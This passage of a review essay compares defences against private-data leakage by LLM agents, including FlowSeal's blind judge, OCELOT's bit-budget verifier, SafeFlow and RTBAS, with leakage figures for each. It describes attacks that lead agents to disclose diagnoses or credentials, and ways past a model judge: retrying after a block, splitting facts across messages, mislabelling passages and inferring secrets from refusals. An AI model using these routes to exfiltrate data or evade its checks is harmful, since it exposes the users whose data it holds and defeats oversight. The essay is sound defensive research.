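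Their own system, FlowSeal, takes the decision away from the agent. Code intercepts every call that writes or shares something. It lets the call through if Mark has approved the recipient and blocks it if the recipient is on a blacklist. For anyone else, it sends a separate model the proposed text and the protected records that the recipient isn't authorised to see. The model returns SAFE or BLOCKED. It isn't given the conversation, so Emily's story about shared notes can't influence it.

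The table shows the percentage of protected items that leaked under three attacks.

| Attack | Agent following the written procedure | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Delete the false entries from a list of diagnoses | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Ask in one channel, collect the answer in another | 43.8% | 2.2% |

Across the eight attacks tested, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3%. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for the written procedure and 75.9% for the most useful of the other defences, but none of those tasks required a secret. In a separate test, Mark was willing to consent and sharing his records was right. FlowSeal shared 32.7% of them, while the other defences shared between 61% and 86%. FlowSeal shared fewer mainly because its agent asked for consent less often.

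Hiding the conversation from the judge seems to matter. On live Gmail and Notion accounts, Shim and colleagues compared FlowSeal with PrivacyChecker, which uses a model to judge whether each disclosure is appropriate in its context. The attacker's page described the disclosure as treatment coordination under US health-privacy law, and PrivacyChecker's model accepted that description. PrivacyChecker leaked 34.7% of the items and FlowSeal leaked none.

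### What the confidentiality theorem assumes

Shim and colleagues prove that

*no run of the agent can write content derived from a protected record to an outside recipient, unless the judge wrongly answers SAFE.*

Once the agent has read a protected record, everything it writes has a label too high for outsiders, so its output can be released only if the judge answers SAFE. The theorem therefore rules out any route around the judge, but it sets no limit on how often the judge is wrong. It would hold even for a judge that always answered SAFE, because every leak would then count as the judge's error. When Shim and colleagues tested such a judge, the shared-page attack extracted 24.9% of the items. With a judge that always answered BLOCKED, no tasks were completed, but measured leakage was still 1.3%, which suggests that differences of about a percentage point in these results may be noise.

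The guarantee also depends on what the judge receives. In one failure, FlowSeal released a health detail that nobody had registered as protected. The proposed output may contain text that an attacker supplied, including instructions aimed at the judge, but Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model. Because the judge examines one write at a time, an attacker could split a fact across several messages that each look harmless. Shim and colleagues mention this attack but didn't test it.

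When the judge blocks a message, the agent can rewrite it and try again. In one published trace, the agent submitted a vaguer draft for a verdict and got SAFE, but the judge then blocked the actual write. The repeated check prevented a leak here, but an inconsistent judge generally gives an agent that keeps retrying more chances to leak the secret. If a judge missed a certain leak 5% of the time, independently on each attempt, at least one of ten attempts would get through about 40% of the time.

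### OCELOT's witness and verifier

Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, use a model as a witness whose evidence ordinary code checks. The model, called the defender, marks each passage of an outgoing message that touches on a secret. It names the secret field, such as a diagnosis or date of birth, and states whether the recipient needs it. It also proposes one of five treatments: keep the passage, make it more general, replace it with a template, redact it or drop it. A program called the verifier then decides what to send:

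1. The verifier looks up the rules for this kind of task and recipient. If none match, it permits only redacting and dropping, with a small budget.
2. The defender labels the message and proposes treatments. In a separate pass, it answers spot-check questions chosen by the verifier.
3. The verifier adds any sensitive fields that the tool's format requires, and treats anything without a valid label as highest risk.
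4. It applies the proposed treatments and checks the result. Every passage that matches a sensitive pattern must have a label, the spot-check answers must agree with the labels, and the message must still serve its purpose.
5. It calculates a leakage cost and compares it with an independent estimate. If the estimate is higher by more than a set margin, it rejects the message.
6. If the cost fits within the remaining budget, the verifier records it in a tamper-evident ledger and sends the message. Otherwise it tries less revealing treatments, and if none works it refuses or asks the user.

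The cost, measured as min-entropy leakage in bits, is

cost = μ × (c₁ + … + cₙ),

where each cᵢ is the charge for one treated passage. If a passage might concern several fields, the verifier uses the highest charge among them, so the defender can't lower the cost by naming a less sensitive field. The multiplier μ is 1 for a service that needs the data, 2 for a partly trusted recipient and 4 for an adversarial one.

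Xie and Li illustrate this with a flight booking and a budget of 4 bits. Giving the airline the passenger's legal name counts as 1.2 bits and the date of birth as 1.4, for a total of 2.6, so the verifier allows it. Giving the same details to a partly trusted search site would count as 5.2 bits, which exceeds the budget.

### The ledger and the calibration

The verifier sends a message only if its cost and all earlier costs together stay within the budget B. It follows by induction that, in every run,

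cost₁ + … + costₖ ≤ B.

This holds whatever the defender does. An attacker who takes over the defender can make it produce false labels but can't change the table of charges or how the charges are added up.

The inequality limits the charges in the ledger, but it limits what an attacker learns only if each charge is at least as large as the real leak, which depends on calibration. Xie and Li had two language models play the attacker on at least 500 examples for each combination of treatment and field, and set the charges to cover about 95% of cases. They then measured leakage with two stronger models. The charges covered the leak in 96.6% of releases against the original models and in 92.1% against the stronger ones. On 200 hand-labelled agent runs, the figure was 89.4%. When the charges were too low against the stronger models, they fell short by only 0.06 bits on average, but a future attacker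 may have a better model.

A passage can also go unrecorded in the ledger. If the defender overlooks the sentence about lithium and the rules contain no pattern for drug names, the verifier sends the sentence and adds nothing to the ledger. The recorded total stays within budget even though the message has revealed the diagnosis. Xie and Li tested attacks designed to hide or mislabel passages, and 1.7% got past the checks. On the hand-labelled runs, 4.1% did.

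Xie and Li ran 4,517 benchmark cases five times each and found no budget overruns in the 22,585 authorised runs. The theorem already guarantees this result for the ledger, so the absence of overruns mainly confirms that the program works as designed. The reported overrun rate seems to include measured leakage as well, because it rose to 14.3% when they stopped treating unlabelled passages as highest risk, a change that doesn't affect the ledger's arithmetic.

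Their main benchmark has 500 agent runs:

| System | Average leakage | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| OCELOT | 0.31 bits | 91.3% |
| OCELOT with fixed rules in place of the defender | 1.07 bits | 81.9% |
| Budget with estimated costs, sending each field in full or not at all | 1.42 bits | 78.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.52 bits | 62.3% |

OCELOT does better than CaMeL on both measures partly because it can send a less precise version of a field, whereas CaMeL must send the whole field or block it. OCELOT made runs 18% longer and used 1.4 times as many tokens. Writing the rules also takes work. Experts draft a set of rules for each kind of task and test it on at least 100 agent runs, and a separate team then spends at least 20 hours trying to break it.

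A budget of 4 bits could still allow an observer who thought a diagnosis had a 1-in-16 chance of being true to become certain of it. The average leak was far smaller, but an average can be small even when a few disclosures are complete.

### SafeFlow's release rule

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also limits the model to supplying evidence, but its rules concern the path data takes between agents. Suppose someone tells a group of agents to read a configuration file, extract an access token and email it to an outsider. One agent reads the file, another rewrites its contents and a third prepares the email. Each step could be part of ordinary work. SafeFlow carries the label "credential" from step to step and holds the email back until it has examined the whole workflow. It then blocks the email because a credential would leave the system.

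A held action may go ahead only if the task requires it, its target is authorised, and no rule forbids the path that led to it. A model can identify passages relevant to these conditions, but its explanation can't remove a label or authorise a release.

The defence reduced the success rate of attacks from 69.3% to 12.7% on 440 harmful workflows, which included unsafe code execution as well as leaks. The agents completed 90.6% of harmless tasks, down from about 95% without the defence. When attackers hid the evidence or split it between agents, their success rate rose to 22.7%.

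SafeFlow always reaches the same decision given the same labels, but a model supplies some of those labels. If the model fails to mark the token as a credential, SafeFlow finds no forbidden path and the email can go out. More detailed labels reduce this risk. Increasing the number of label types from four to fourteen reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 22.1% to 8.9%, but raised the false alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.4%.

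### Asking a person

A person may know things that no label records, such as whether Alice minds her assistant knowing about a hospital visit. Approval prompts are common. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found them in 15 production systems. But people stop reading prompts that appear too often.

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that prompts the user only when a label check fails. Before each step, a screener picks out the parts of the history that the agent needs. The system joins their labels, hides everything more restricted than the joined label, and lets the agent choose a tool call. The call runs if the policy allows it with that label; otherwise the user decides. A mistake by the screener can cause a needless prompt or spoil the task, but it can't release a correctly labelled secret unnoticed, because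 the agent never sees the hidden material.

Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS on 37 cases they wrote themselves, involving payments, flights and shopping. Asking the user before every tool call led to an unnecessary request for approval in 11 cases. RTBAS made unnecessary requests in 3 cases with a language model as the screener, and in 6 with a small network trained on attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output. With the language model as the screener, the agent completed 40% of tasks if the user refused every request and 83% if the user approved every one.

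No real users took part, so these results show how often the system prompts users but not how well they would answer. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) has the same limitation, because it counts the calls that need approval under an information-flow policy and assumes that the user approves all of them.

Users may approve permission prompts without considering them. Only 3 of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

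An experiment by Anthropic provides stronger evidence. According to Hyrax, a software vendor that summarised the results, 1,053 testers each faced a dangerous command during a coding session, and 13.6% stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's model classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and a dangerous command may be easier to recognise than a sentence that reveals a secret. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 ambiguous permission cases, in which the classifier missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. A model's decisions may also differ from those of the person it stands in for. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), models given a user's stated preferences matched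 the user's choice on 70% of phone-app permissions.

People seem to do better with fewer, larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of its proposed plans but only 3% of individual prompts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared a full log of an agent's actions with a display of their combined consequences. Reviewers who saw the consequences decided faster and approved fewer unsafe actions, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals.

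The system must also follow the person's decision. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found four public workflows built with the automation tool n8n that carried out a protected action after the person chose "Reject".

### When a refusal gives the answer away

In the list attack on Jane's agent, Emily mixes real and invented diagnoses on a page and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing secret, but the entries it leaves are Mark's real diagnoses. Keeping an entry is therefore an output, just as deleting one is.

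A judge that makes no mistakes can leak in the same way. Suppose Emily asks the agent to post ten sentences of the form "Mark has X", each with a different illness, and exactly one is true. If the judge blocks only the true sentence, the other nine appear on the page and the missing one reveals Mark's illness. If all ten illnesses were equally likely, this leaks log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

FlowSeal's judge gives no reason for its verdict. This hides some information, but the verdict is still visible. In one trace, the agent responded to a block by creating a page that said it wouldn't share the information. The judge is instructed to block denials as well as confirmations, but this would stop Emily's test only if the judge blocked all ten sentences. OCELOT has a related gap because a rejected message adds nothing to the ledger, so the budget doesn't count what a recipient can infer from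 silence.

A person's approval decisions can also leak information. If a colleague asks whether Alice's appointment is medical, and she answers "no" when it isn't but declines to comment when it is, the colleague learns the answer either way. The timing of a reply can leak information too. RTBAS pauses for approval only when restricted data may have influenced a call, so a delay suggests that it did. Zhong and colleagues exclude timing from their attacker's knowledge.

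One remedy is to make a refusal look like an ordinary answer, as the calendar contract does by sending `none` after a failed check. Another is to base the refusal only on facts the requester may already know. For example, the agent could refuse every request to post about anyone's health, whether or not the statement is true, but this rule would also block harmless posts. If neither remedy is practical, the designer should treat the refusal as one of the possible outputs and count the information it reveals as part of the leakage.

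### Rigid types or fallible judges

The argument for letting a model judge meaning is that much useful work is prose, which fixed types can't express. The most direct evidence comes from OCELOT, which compared a trained model with fixed rules while keeping the verifier, treatments and budget the same. The model raised the share of tasks completed from 81.9% to 91.3%. It also reduced leakage, because the rules missed facts that the text only implied. Fixed rules can therefore be both less useful and less safe when they have to interpret free text.

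The argument for deterministic checks is that a judge's errors leak secrets, and attackers can search for errors. A judge that is wrong in 2% of test cases may be wrong nearly every time on a particular wording, which is all an attacker needs. In Shim and colleagues' tests, strengthening a prompt against known attacks cut the leakage from one of them from 3.4% to 1.9%. But the shared-page attack, which the prompt's designers hadn't anticipated, extracted 52.2% of the items with the stronger prompt and 31.8% with the weaker one. FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% under eight attacks, but none of them was optimised to fool its judge, so a determined attacker might extract more. By contrast, the capacity bound on a typed reply holds however clever the attacker is.

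Nobody has yet compared a typed contract, a model judge and a human reviewer on the same tasks, with attackers who have had time to adapt to each. The published figures also use different measures. FlowSeal reports leaked items, OCELOT reports bits, SafeFlow reports successful attacks, and RTBAS reports needless prompts.

For now, the evidence supports using fixed types wherever the task allows them. Where the output has to be prose, keeping unneeded secrets out of the agent's context prevents a mistake by the judge from releasing them. Code should send every message to a judge that can't see the requester's side of the conversation, and should limit how often the agent may retry after a block. A person can then review the few releases that would do the most harm, taking their likely consequences into account.
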